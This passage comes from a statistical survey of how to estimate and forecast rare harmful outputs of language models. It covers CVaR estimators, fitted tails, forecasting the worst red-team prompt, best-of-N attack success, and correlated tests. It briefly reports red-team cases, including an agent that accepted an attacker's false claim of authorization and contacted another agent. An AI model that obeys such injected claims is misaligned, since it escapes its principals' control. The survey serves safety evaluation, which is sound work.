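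The second term in the error bound comes from errors in $\hat v$, and a different formula would avoid most of it. For a Pareto distribution with $a$ = 3, the true CVaR at level 0.99 is 6.96. If $\hat v$ is slightly too low, so that 1.1% of outputs exceed it instead of 1%, the split-sample method would give 7.42 even with unlimited data in the other half. The formula that defined CVaR earlier, $v + E[(X-v)^+]/(1-q)$, gives 6.97 with the same $\hat v$, because the errors in its two terms almost cancel. *Robust Estimation and Inference for Expected Shortfall Regression with Many Regressors* (He, Tan and Zhou, 2022) uses this property to estimate how CVaR depends on known features of each case. It first estimates VaR, then fits CVaR with a method that limits the influence of extreme observations.

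The choice of robust mean matters even more for the rare loss. Holland and Haress use 15 blocks for median-of-means in their simulations. Splitting each half of the 3,000 outputs into 15 blocks puts 100 outputs in each block, and the estimate is zero in 99.8% of tests. If testers knew σ, Catoni's estimator would give an estimate of 0.17$L$ for a half with three losses.

The simulation results support this. Holland and Haress drew 10,000 samples for each combination of distribution, sample size and level, using folded normal, log-normal and Pareto distributions. Catoni's estimator did best overall. Median-of-means and the truncation rule of Prashanth and colleagues are biased, so they had larger errors on average than the ordinary mean.

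The methods also differ in how quickly their guarantees weaken at more extreme levels:

| Estimator | Assumption about the tail | What testers need to calculate it | As $q$ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated (Prashanth and colleagues) | finite $p$-th moment, $1 < p \le 2$ | $p$, $M$ and δ | error bound grows at least like $1/(1-q)$ |
| Clipped (Kagrecha and colleagues) | finite $p$-th moment, $p > 1$ | the cap $b$ | with finite variance, outputs needed grow like $1/(1-q)^3$ |
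| Median of block CVaRs (Kagrecha and colleagues) | finite $p$-th moment, $p > 1$ | the number of blocks | with finite variance, block length needed grows at least like $1/(1-q)^2$ |
| Split-sample (Holland and Haress) | finite variance, steady slope near VaR | δ, and σ for some robust means | error bound grows at least like $1/(1-q)$ |

None of these assumptions holds if $a$ is 1 or less. Another option is to fit a curve to the tail and calculate CVaR from it, which means assuming a shape for the tail instead of a limit on a moment.

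### CVaR in language-model benchmarks

Research on language models has used CVaR mainly to compare models. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023), an early example of risk-aware ranking, uses stochastic dominance, which compares whole distributions instead of single summaries. When second-order dominance is applied to harm, one model dominates another if its CVaR is no higher than the other's at every level $q$. This ranking does not depend on one chosen level, but it often leaves pairs of models unranked because each is better at some levels.

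SHARP, the January 2026 benchmark of social harm introduced earlier, instead makes CVaR at level 0.95 its main safety statistic. With 901 prompts, each model's CVaR is an average over about 45 prompts. Abhishek and colleagues use the plug-in estimate and calculate intervals with the bootstrap: they draw 901 prompts with replacement from the original 901, recalculate CVaR, and repeat this 10,000 times. Seven of the eleven models show the range of results:

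| Model | Mean severity | CVaR at level 0.95 | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

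Ranking the eleven models by CVaR instead of the mean changed only the order of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the swap described earlier. The mean, which is CVaR at level 0, favours Claude, while CVaR at the higher level favours Gemini, so neither model dominates the other in this sample. In Abhishek and colleagues' own figures, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek rank seventh and eighth by both measures, and the 95% interval for the difference in their CVaR includes zero, although the paper presents them as a pair whose order depends on the measure.

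The published figures do not support their claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Whenever two models' CVaRs differ at least twofold, their means differ by a factor of at least 2.8. On this benchmark, the mean already provides most of the information that CVaR gives about which models are worse.

The ranking of models depended more on the choice of judges than on the choice between CVaR and the mean or on the CVaR level. Leaving out either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reversed the order of three pairs of models, while replacing the mean with CVaR reversed one pair. Changing the CVaR level to 0.90 or 0.975 also reversed one pair.

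### Ranking models and certifying one

Ranking models by CVaR is easier than certifying that one model's CVaR is below a limit, because some errors cancel when models are compared. In SHARP, every model answers the same prompts and is scored by the same judges, so unusually hard prompts or strict judges tend to raise all the scores together. Abhishek and colleagues compared the models on the same resampled prompts and could separate 44 of the 55 pairs at the 95% level.

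Errors don't cancel if they are larger for some tails than for others. In another simulation by Kagrecha and colleagues, the best of ten options had a CVaR of 2.55 and a tail exponent of 2.75. The other nine had a CVaR of 3.00 and heavier tails, with an exponent of 2. The algorithm ranked the options by a score that gave CVaR a weight of 0.9 and the mean a weight of 0.1. It did poorly with block medians, which underestimate heavier tails the most. A developer who used block medians to choose between models could therefore favour the model with the more dangerous tail.

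When the better of two options has a power-law tail, more data reduces the chance of picking the wrong one only slowly. Kagrecha and colleagues prove that in this case the chance can't fall exponentially with the amount of data, for any method that eventually picks correctly whenever some moment above the first is finite.

Certifying a model requires an accurate estimate, and sampling error alone can change the decision. With a SHARP tolerance of 4.5, five of the eleven models pass if the rule uses the estimate. Only four pass if the upper end of the interval must also be below 4.5, because Qwen3-235B's interval reaches 4.67. Even the stricter rule misses some uncertainty, because the bootstrap reuses the test's prompts and so can't reveal a severe failure on a kind of prompt the test left out. Each model also answered each prompt only once, so the intervals do not separate out how much a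 model's answers vary between tries.

The severity scale can also change the CVaR estimate. SHARP converts a harm score $h$ between 0 and 1 into $-\log(1-h+0.000001)$, where the constant keeps the result finite when $h$ is 1. A response with the maximum score on one kind of harm therefore gets a severity of 13.8 from that kind alone. With a constant of one billionth, it would get 20.7. A few such responses among the worst 45 could then push a model over a fixed tolerance even though its behaviour had not changed. The models' ranking might well stay the same.

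The data also can't determine which level $q$ to use. At level 0.99, SHARP's CVaR would be estimated from only nine prompts per model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one language model that can adjust to different CVaR levels while in use. It does not say how users or designers should choose the level, and it attributes this difficulty to CVaR itself, not to the training method.

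## Can the unseen part of the tail be extrapolated?

Testers can extrapolate the unseen part of the tail if they assume that the tail keeps a particular shape beyond the data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare values, supplies that shape, so testers can estimate CVaR at levels where they have almost no observations. These estimates are very sensitive to small errors in ξ. Several groups have had more success with the narrower problem of forecasting how likely a language model is to produce a harmful output, but they do not forecast how much harm it would cause.

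Zhou and others modeled the shape of the tail by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to excesses above a threshold. The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem justifies this fit only in the limit as the threshold rises. It does not establish how high the threshold must be, or how far beyond the largest observation the fitted curve will hold.

### CVaR from a fitted tail

Suppose $n_{\text{exc}}$ of $n$ severities exceed the threshold $u$, and let $s = n_{\text{exc}}/(n(1-q))$. If 5% of outputs exceed $u$ and $q$ = 0.99, then $s$ = 5, because the worst 1% of cases are five times rarer than the cases above the threshold. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, give the standard formulas:

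$$\text{VaR}_q \approx u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(s^{\xi}-1\right), \qquad \text{CVaR}_q \approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right).$$

The second formula holds only if ξ is below 1. When ξ = 0, the tail is exponential and CVaR is exactly σ above VaR, as the formulas in *New Bayesian method for estimation of Value at Risk* (2023) imply. As ξ approaches 1, the division by $1-\xi$ makes CVaR grow without limit. The following values use $u$ = 10 and σ = 10, with 5% of outputs above $u$:

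| ξ | VaR at level 0.99 | CVaR at level 0.99 | CVaR at level 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 36 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 79 | 273 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 143 | 732 |
| 0.8 | 43 | 224 | 1,430 |
| 0.9 | 46 | 472 | 3,760 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 971 | 8,660 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 4,970 | 48,600 |
| 1 | 50 | infinite | infinite |

As ξ increases from 0.7 to 0.99, VaR rises by a quarter and CVaR rises 35-fold. If ξ is estimated at 0.7 from a test of 2,000 outputs, its 95% interval is about 0.37 to 1.03, as calculated earlier. Over that interval, with $u$ and σ fixed, the CVaR at level 0.99 could be anything from 61 to infinity.

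The fitted tail still has advantages over the plug-in estimate. At level 0.999, a plug-in CVaR from 2,000 outputs is the average of two severities, whereas the fitted tail uses all 100 above the threshold. The usual standard error for a plug-in CVaR is valid only for ξ below 1/2, but Troop and colleagues derive one for the fitted tail that is valid for any positive ξ below 1. They simulated 1,000 samples from each of 15 heavy-tailed distributions, with up to 50,000 observations per sample, and estimated CVaR at level 0.998. Their version of the method, which corrects for the bias caused by a low threshold, had the smallest root-mean-square error in all but a few cases, all of which had 5,000 observations per sample.

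Their confidence intervals were less dependable. For most distributions, the 95% intervals contained the true CVaR about 95% of the time. Coverage fell to 73%, even with 50,000 observations, for the worst distribution, whose tail approaches the generalized Pareto shape slowly. With fewer observations, the intervals can be absurd. In the table's example with ξ = 0.7 and 100 observations above the threshold, the formula gives a standard error of about 81 for a CVaR of 143, so the 95% interval would run from −17 to 302. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is too low because the interval for ξ includes values for which the CVaR is infinite.

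### When the assumed shape is wrong

*Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, Winter Simulation Conference, 2025) compares how much data such fits require with how much is required for counting, which divides the number of observations above a level by the total. To estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% with 95% confidence, counting takes about 480 million observations. If the analyst knows that the distribution is exactly Pareto and only has to estimate its exponent, the paper's formula gives about 150,000.

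Ahn and colleagues found that fitting the more flexible generalized Pareto distribution needed more data than counting for probabilities of about 1 in a million or larger. They call this sobering because analysts often apply extreme value theory to probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100.

This result comes partly from their choice of estimators, a version of the Hill estimator for ξ and median-of-means for the scale. Maximum likelihood, which picks the ξ and σ that make the data most probable, is more efficient when the tail is generalized Pareto. The standard large-sample formula suggests that maximum likelihood would need only about 430,000 observations for the distribution in their simulation, which has ξ = 0.5.

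Assuming the wrong shape for the tail is harder to fix with more data. Ahn and colleagues also tried a distribution whose density is proportional to $(\log(1+x)/(1+x))^3$. Its tail is close to a power law, but the logarithm makes it deviate slightly at every threshold. With more than a billion observations, their fitted estimate of a one-in-a-million probability was still not within 10% of the truth at any threshold they tried. Counting how often the event occurred would have reached that accuracy with half as many observations. In another example, they fitted a normal distribution and a generalized Pareto distribution to data with mean 10 and variance 2. The normal distribution gave a probability of about 4 in a million of exceeding 16.3, and the generalized Pareto gave one about 1,000 times higher.

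*On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (Sasaki and Wang, 2022) proves that the usual confidence intervals cannot cover this kind of error. An interval for ξ that is reliable for every nearly Pareto tail must be wide enough to allow for the worst bias that small departures from Pareto could cause. The size of that bias depends on how quickly the tail settles into a power law, and the analyst has to assume that rate.

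Sasaki and Wang's rule of thumb allows for a bias of 10% of the estimated ξ. If the 100 largest severities give a Hill estimate of 0.7, the usual 95% interval is 0.56 to 0.84, and theirs is 0.49 to 0.91. With the table's values of $u$ and σ, the wider interval raises the upper limit for CVaR at level 0.99 from about 280 to about 510. They chose the 10% and did not estimate it from data, so a regulator would have to decide whether it suits harm from language models.

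### Forecasting the worst prompt

Most red-team prompts fail, but some come closer to succeeding than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near-misses to forecast what will happen when a model meets far more prompts than the testers tried. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each of $m$ test prompts, the chance that a single try succeeds.
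2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each is. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as roughly a one-in-1,000 score.
4. Fit a straight line to the scores and the logarithms of their rarities.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

A straight line here means that the tail of the scores is exponential, so the method fixes ξ = 0 on the converted scale instead of estimating it. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies $\log p$ by the same fraction. Suppose the one-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the one-in-1,000 prompt has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third at each step, so the forecast is $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, for the one-in-10,000 prompt and $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%,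 for the one-in-100,000 prompt.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, the forecasts used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

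The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. The successful 72% of forecasts were off by at most a factor of ten, so the others must have been off by at least about 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. Most of these probabilities were tiny, though, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Most such errors would not affect a threshold based only on whether any prompt works more than half the time.

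Two other forecasts used the same line:

| Quantity | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, one try per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

(Errors are in orders of magnitude. The last row uses 1,000 test prompts.)

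More data reduced the line's error much more than the bell curve's. In the first row, going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts reduced the error by 0.68 orders of magnitude for the line and 0.08 for the bell curve.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This takes little compute, but a model can phrase the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a key term anywhere in the response. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

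Angell and colleagues replace the fixed sentence with importance sampling, which estimates the probability of any response that a judge would call harmful. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%, and the predictions matched well. This is a fairly easy test of extrapolation because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both.

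Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion queries a day has to extrapolate by six orders of magnitude to cover one day's queries. The forecasts also did not include margins of error, and they assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model would violate that assumption.

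### Why the forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of this forecast into parts:

$$\text{forecast}-\text{truth} = \text{noise} + \text{curvature} - \text{missing rare inputs} + \text{remainder}.$$

The noise comes from treating the highest of 1,000 scores as exactly a one-in-1,000 score. About one time in ten, the highest score is actually a one-in-10,000 score or rarer. This noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from a scale factor. With ten scores, the noise makes forecasts too high on average, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

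Curvature is how far the true tail bends away from a straight line. The forecast is too high if the scores have a tail lighter than an exponential, and too low if the tail is heavier. For power-law tails, the remainder in the equation is about as large as the noise no matter how big the test is, so the split is least informative for the heaviest tails.

Extrapolation can underestimate harm most severely when the test misses a rare kind of input. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of ten billion includes about a hundred. If the test includes none, the line fitted to its scores describes only ordinary prompts. If those scores carry no information about the rare prompts, no forecasting method that uses only those scores can do better.

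Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on real user prompts labeled "toxic" in the public dataset WildChat. The risk score was based on the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one test, chosen for its large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60.

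The difference from Jones and colleagues' 34% may come from the prompts. For each substance, one model wrote all of their prompts from one set of instructions, so the prompts were probably quite alike. Real prompts cover many topics and include rare kinds that a small sample misses. The WildChat result is more worrying for a release threshold because a deployed model also faces real users.

### Training a model to be easier to forecast

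Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the straight line fits. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment set. They fit the line to the test set, measure its errors on the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce those errors.

A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, for instance if its ordinary scores rose toward the extreme ones. In an early run with no safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising a risk score.

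One of the two main experiments was a game in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. Strong attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold, compared with less than 6-fold for directly training the model to leak less.

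In the other experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. The new method cut the squared error 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training to earn more reward did. Adding a correction fitted to past forecasts brought the reduction to 52-fold for the new method and 26-fold for ordinary training. Reductions of 60-fold and 14-fold in squared error mean that the errors themselves shrank by factors of about 8 and 4.

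The main method also changed the models a great deal. It lowered the highest probability of leaking the password by about 40 orders of magnitude, and a first attempt on WildChat prompts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version, which keeps each risk score close to its original value, left the models answering normally. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in a harder version of the password game and 3.2-fold on WildChat, so the error itself roughly halved.

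Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score covers only the first word of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model leaked it in none.

The main limit for a regulator is that training needs examples of the rare inputs. All the new test sets contained the same kinds of input as the training sets. A kind of attack missing from training could still produce failures far above the line.

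### More attempts at the same request

An attacker can also keep trying one request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in $N$ attempts. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that never succeed then falls like $N^{-\alpha}$, where α is small if many requests have almost no chance. If testers have already made $n$ attempts at each request, the forecast is

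$$\text{success}(N) \approx 1-\big(1-\text{success}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For example, suppose 80% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. At 1,000 attempts, the share that has not succeeded falls by a factor of $10^{0.4}$, or about 2.5, from 20% to 8%, so the forecast is that 92% succeed. A naive method that used each request's observed success rate could not forecast more than 80%, because it would assign zero probability of success to any request that had failed in all 100 attempts.

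Feng and colleagues tested 159 requests with three attack methods, two target models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. The largest error was about 6 points. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low and two were too high, so the errors mostly made the models look safer than they were.

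Attack rankings also changed with the number of attempts. One attack did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so evaluators who base a threshold on single attempts could focus on the wrong attack.

These forecasts go only tenfold beyond the data and cover only the same requests. The beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted success rate approaches 100% as $N$ grows. If a model can never fulfil some requests, perhaps because it lacks the knowledge, forecasts for very large $N$ will be too high.

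### From probabilities to losses

These language-model forecasts are all of probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so there is a limit to how far they can underestimate. If the forecast for the worst prompt is 1.7%, the true probability can be at most about 60 times the forecast. Losses have no comparable limit near the range of the observed data.

To forecast CVaR in money or deaths, a developer would also need the distribution of losses from the outputs that succeed. In the table above, moving ξ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies CVaR at level 0.99 by more than ten, so an error that small in the ξ of the loss distribution distorts the result as much as a tenfold error in the forecast probability. The forecasting studies contain no data on these losses. They classify each output only as harmful or not harmful, so a partial hint that meets the definition counts the same as a complete working plan.

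## What happens when the tests are not independent?

Dependent tests provide less information than the same number of independent tests. If a rare failure affects whole groups of similar prompts together, 1,000 outputs may reveal no more about it than 40 independent ones would. Median-of-means still works if the dependence fades as the test goes on, but it does not fade when a tester finds a working attack and keeps using it. Testers can often restore independence by treating each group of related tests as a single block, but this may leave very few blocks.

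### Where the dependence comes from

Red-team results can depend on one another for at least five reasons:

- Testers reword the same request many times. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one set of 195 test prompts shrinks to 75 once paraphrases of the same question count together.
- Testers sample several outputs from one prompt.
- Each turn of a conversation depends on what came before it.
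- The same people or models write the attacks or judge the responses. When language models rated the same answers ten times each in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the repeated ratings agreed so closely that ten were worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones on the benchmark VerifyBench.
- Each attempt in an adaptive campaign builds on earlier results. *GreyZone* (2026) describes an AI agent that rejected an automated attacker's first request. The attacker then claimed to have authorization, which the agent accepted, and told the agent to contact a second agent.

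### The design effect

Survey statisticians correct for such grouping with the design effect. If $n$ outputs come in groups of $m$, and severities within a group have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the sample mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The bracketed term is the design effect, and $n$ divided by it is the effective sample size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of $m$ = 25 and $\rho$ = 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, so 1,000 outputs are equivalent to about 294 independent ones. Adding more paraphrases to each group helps little, because a group can never be equivalent to more than $1/\rho$ independent outputs, which is ten in this example.

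When tests are correlated, they can provide much less information than their number suggests. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studied when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Questions based on the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so each group provided little more information than one independent question. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), accounting for the grouping of questions into 14 topic categories raised the number needed to distinguish two neighbouring models from 432 to 13,621.

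Grouping doesn't always matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that it had almost no effect in data from Arena, where people compare models' answers, because users there rarely repeat a prompt.

### Why this is only a rough guide for tails

The design effect describes the variance of an average, and severe failures may cluster more or less than ordinary results do. The formula does not apply if the variance is infinite.

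Suppose a test has 40 families of 25 paraphrases. One family in 1,000 makes the model fail on every wording, which adds 10.5 to the severity. Ordinary severities vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation within families is then about 0.1, and the effective sample size is 294 as before. But the test has only 40 chances to include a failing family:

| Way of counting | Chance that the test contains no failures |
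|---|---|
| 1,000 independent outputs | 37% |
| Effective sample size of 294 | 75% |
| 40 families | 96% |

The last row is correct here. Kaur describes using the effective sample size in such a calculation as a first-order heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate. With $\rho$ = 0.1, that model gives 61%, which is further from the correct value. The model needs the correlation between failures, not between severities. The correlation between failures is 1 in this example, but a test with no failures provides no information about it.

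Extreme value theory has a separate measure for this, the extremal index, which *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026) defines as the inverse of the average number of extremes per cluster. Analysts can estimate it by dividing the number of clusters by the number of observations above a high threshold. Failures in the example come in groups of 25, so the index is 1/25 and the 1,000 outputs count as 40 independent ones. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) points out that the index can also be 1 for dependent data if the extremes do not cluster. The index is harder to define when the distribution changes over time (*Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences*, 2019), as it does in a campaign that improves as it goes.

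Clustering affects every tail estimate described so far. In a test of 1,000 outputs, one failing family could supply all ten of the severities that the plug-in CVaR at level 0.99 averages. In a fitted tail, if 100 severities above the threshold come in clusters of five nearly identical values, they carry about as much information as 20 independent severities, and the standard error of an estimated ξ of 0.7 rises from 0.17 to about 0.38.

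The bootstrap can allow for clusters by resampling whole families, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. But if every family gives the same result, the interval has zero width. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that such an interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty.

### Prompts and responses in the Claude 2 test

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how the question changes depending on whether the unit is a prompt or a response. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts and found that it gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported those two numbers. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, for a total of 1,640.

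Four out of 328 prompts is 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% if the prompts are independent. This estimates the share of such prompts that lead to a harmful result under Anthropic's procedure. A user who sends one prompt and receives one response faces the rate per response instead, which can't be calculated because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If a case means a prompt with at least one harmful response, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Under that definition, sampling 50 responses per prompt would probably have flagged more prompts without changing the rate per response.

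Responses to the same prompt were not independent either. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses went wrong in one of the flagged cases. That is far above the overall rate, so the 1,640 responses cannot count as 1,640 independent trials.

### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if the expert chooses each prompt based on the previous answers. The attempts are not independent, and their chances of success change as the expert learns. A second trial must start over with a different tester or random seed and no information from the first. *Cortex* uses the same rule for attacks that take several passes.

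Suppose all 100 attempts in one campaign fail. If the attempts were independent trials with the same chance of success, the upper bound on that chance would be about 3% at 95% confidence. If the whole campaign counts as one trial, the upper bound on the chance that a campaign of this kind succeeds is 95%. Ten failed campaigns would lower that bound to 26%, and 59 would lower it to just below 5%. Kaur argues that a few campaigns can still be strong evidence if they nearly always succeed against unsafe models and rarely succeed against safe ones.

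### Median-of-means when dependence fades

The earlier theorem for median-of-means requires the blocks to be independent. *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means* (Lovas and Tukora, October 2026) replaces this with a weaker requirement, α-mixing, which means that distant parts of a sequence are nearly independent.

To measure the dependence, take any event $G$ that concerns outputs up to some point in the test, and any event $H$ that concerns outputs at least $g$ places later. The mixing coefficient $\alpha(g)$ is the largest possible value of $|P(G \text{ and } H)-P(G)P(H)|$. It is zero for independent data and never more than 1/4. The theorem has three assumptions:

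- Every output has the same severity distribution.
- The average of $|X|^r$ is finite for some $r$ above 1.
- $\alpha(g)$ falls at least as fast as $g^{-d}$ for some positive $d$ other than 1.

Testers split the outputs into $k$ consecutive blocks of $m$ each. If $m$ is large enough for the accepted error $\varepsilon$, each block's average misses the true mean by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $\frac12-\Delta$, for some positive $\Delta$. For any whole number $g$ from 2 to $\frac27 k\Delta$, the chance that the median misses by $\varepsilon$ or more is then at most

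$$4\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta k}{7g}\log\Big(1+\frac{2\Delta k/7}{k+g}\Big)\right)+\frac{28}{\Delta}\,\alpha(gm).$$

The first term shrinks as the number of blocks grows. The second accounts for dependence between blocks that lie $g$ apart. A larger $g$ reduces the second term but increases the first.

For a fixed error and block length, the failure probability falls exponentially with $n$ if the data are independent. If dependence fades exponentially, Lovas and Tukora prove that the failure probability falls at the rate $\kappa^{\sqrt n}$ for some $\kappa$ below 1, so four times as much data squares it instead of raising it to the fourth power. If dependence fades like $g^{-d}$ with $d$ above 1, the failure probability falls only at the rate $n^{-d}\log^d n$.

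The block length also grows quickly as the accepted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. When the variance is finite, halving $\varepsilon$ requires blocks 16 times as long, compared with four times as long for independent data. Lovas and Tukora acknowledge that their accuracy rates are not optimal. They checked most of the paper's main arguments in the proof assistant Lean, but not the step that bounds a single block's error in this theorem.

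#### VaR and CVaR

To estimate VaR, Lovas and Tukora calculate each block's share of outputs at or below a given severity, take the median share across blocks, and find the severity at which that median reaches $q$. This requires no finite moment, but it requires long blocks. Even when outputs are independent, their recommended condition requires about 2,400 outputs per block to place VaR at level 0.99 between the 98.5th and 99.5th percentiles. The binomial interval described earlier is nearly as precise with 1,000 independent outputs in total.

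The paper's two CVaR estimators start from the formula $v+E[(X-v)^+]/(1-q)$ and replace the average with median-of-means. One minimizes the result over a range of $v$ known to contain VaR, and the other sets $v$ to the estimated VaR. In the second, an error of size $\varepsilon$ in VaR adds only a term of order $\varepsilon^2$ to the error in CVaR, because of the same cancellation that helped in the Pareto example. But both estimators take a median over blocks, so they can miss a rare loss entirely.

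*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) studies the plug-in CVaR under a stronger mixing condition, where dependence fades roughly exponentially. It finds that $n$ dependent observations are about as informative as $n/\log n$ independent ones, apart from constants, and its lower bound implies that no method can avoid this loss. The loss is possible even when dependence fades quickly because an event with probability near $1/n$ can occur in runs of about $\log n$ observations without violating the mixing condition. Such an event is too rare to affect the mixing coefficients much.

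### Does dependence fade in red-teaming?

Dependence can fade with distance in a fixed list of prompts. If the families of prompts are independent and testers keep each family together in the list, $\alpha(g)$ is zero once $g$ reaches the size of a family. The theorem then applies, provided that outputs at every position have the same severity distribution.

An adaptive campaign usually violates the assumptions. Later attempts tend to be better than earlier ones, so they do not share a distribution, and it is unclear which mean the estimate should approach. Reusing a successful attack also creates lasting dependence. Suppose a tester has a 1% chance of finding an attack early on that always works and, if they find it, uses it for the rest of the campaign. An early discovery guarantees success at every later attempt, so $\alpha(g)$ is at least 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 at any distance. With $\Delta$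 = 1/4, the second term of the bound is about 1.1, so the theorem gives no guarantee however long the campaign runs.

Testers would also have trouble checking the mixing assumption. Lovas and Tukora note that mixing coefficients are rarely known and are difficult to estimate from a single sequence. Analysts in finance can rely on known mixing rates for standard models of returns, but no comparable model exists for how a red-teamer learns.

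### Whole families or campaigns as blocks

A safer method is to put all related outputs into the same block. The blocks are then independent if the families or campaigns are, and the original theorem applies without any assumption about dependence inside a block. With 40 families of 25 outputs and $\rho$ = 0.1, using one family per block gives an error bound of 0.74σ, compared with 0.40σ if the outputs in each block were independent.

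The number of blocks limits how small the failure probability can be:

| Independent units, one per block | Failure probability, theorem's bound | Failure probability, exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 families | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| 24 families | 5% | 0.7% |
| 14 topic categories | 17% | 4% |
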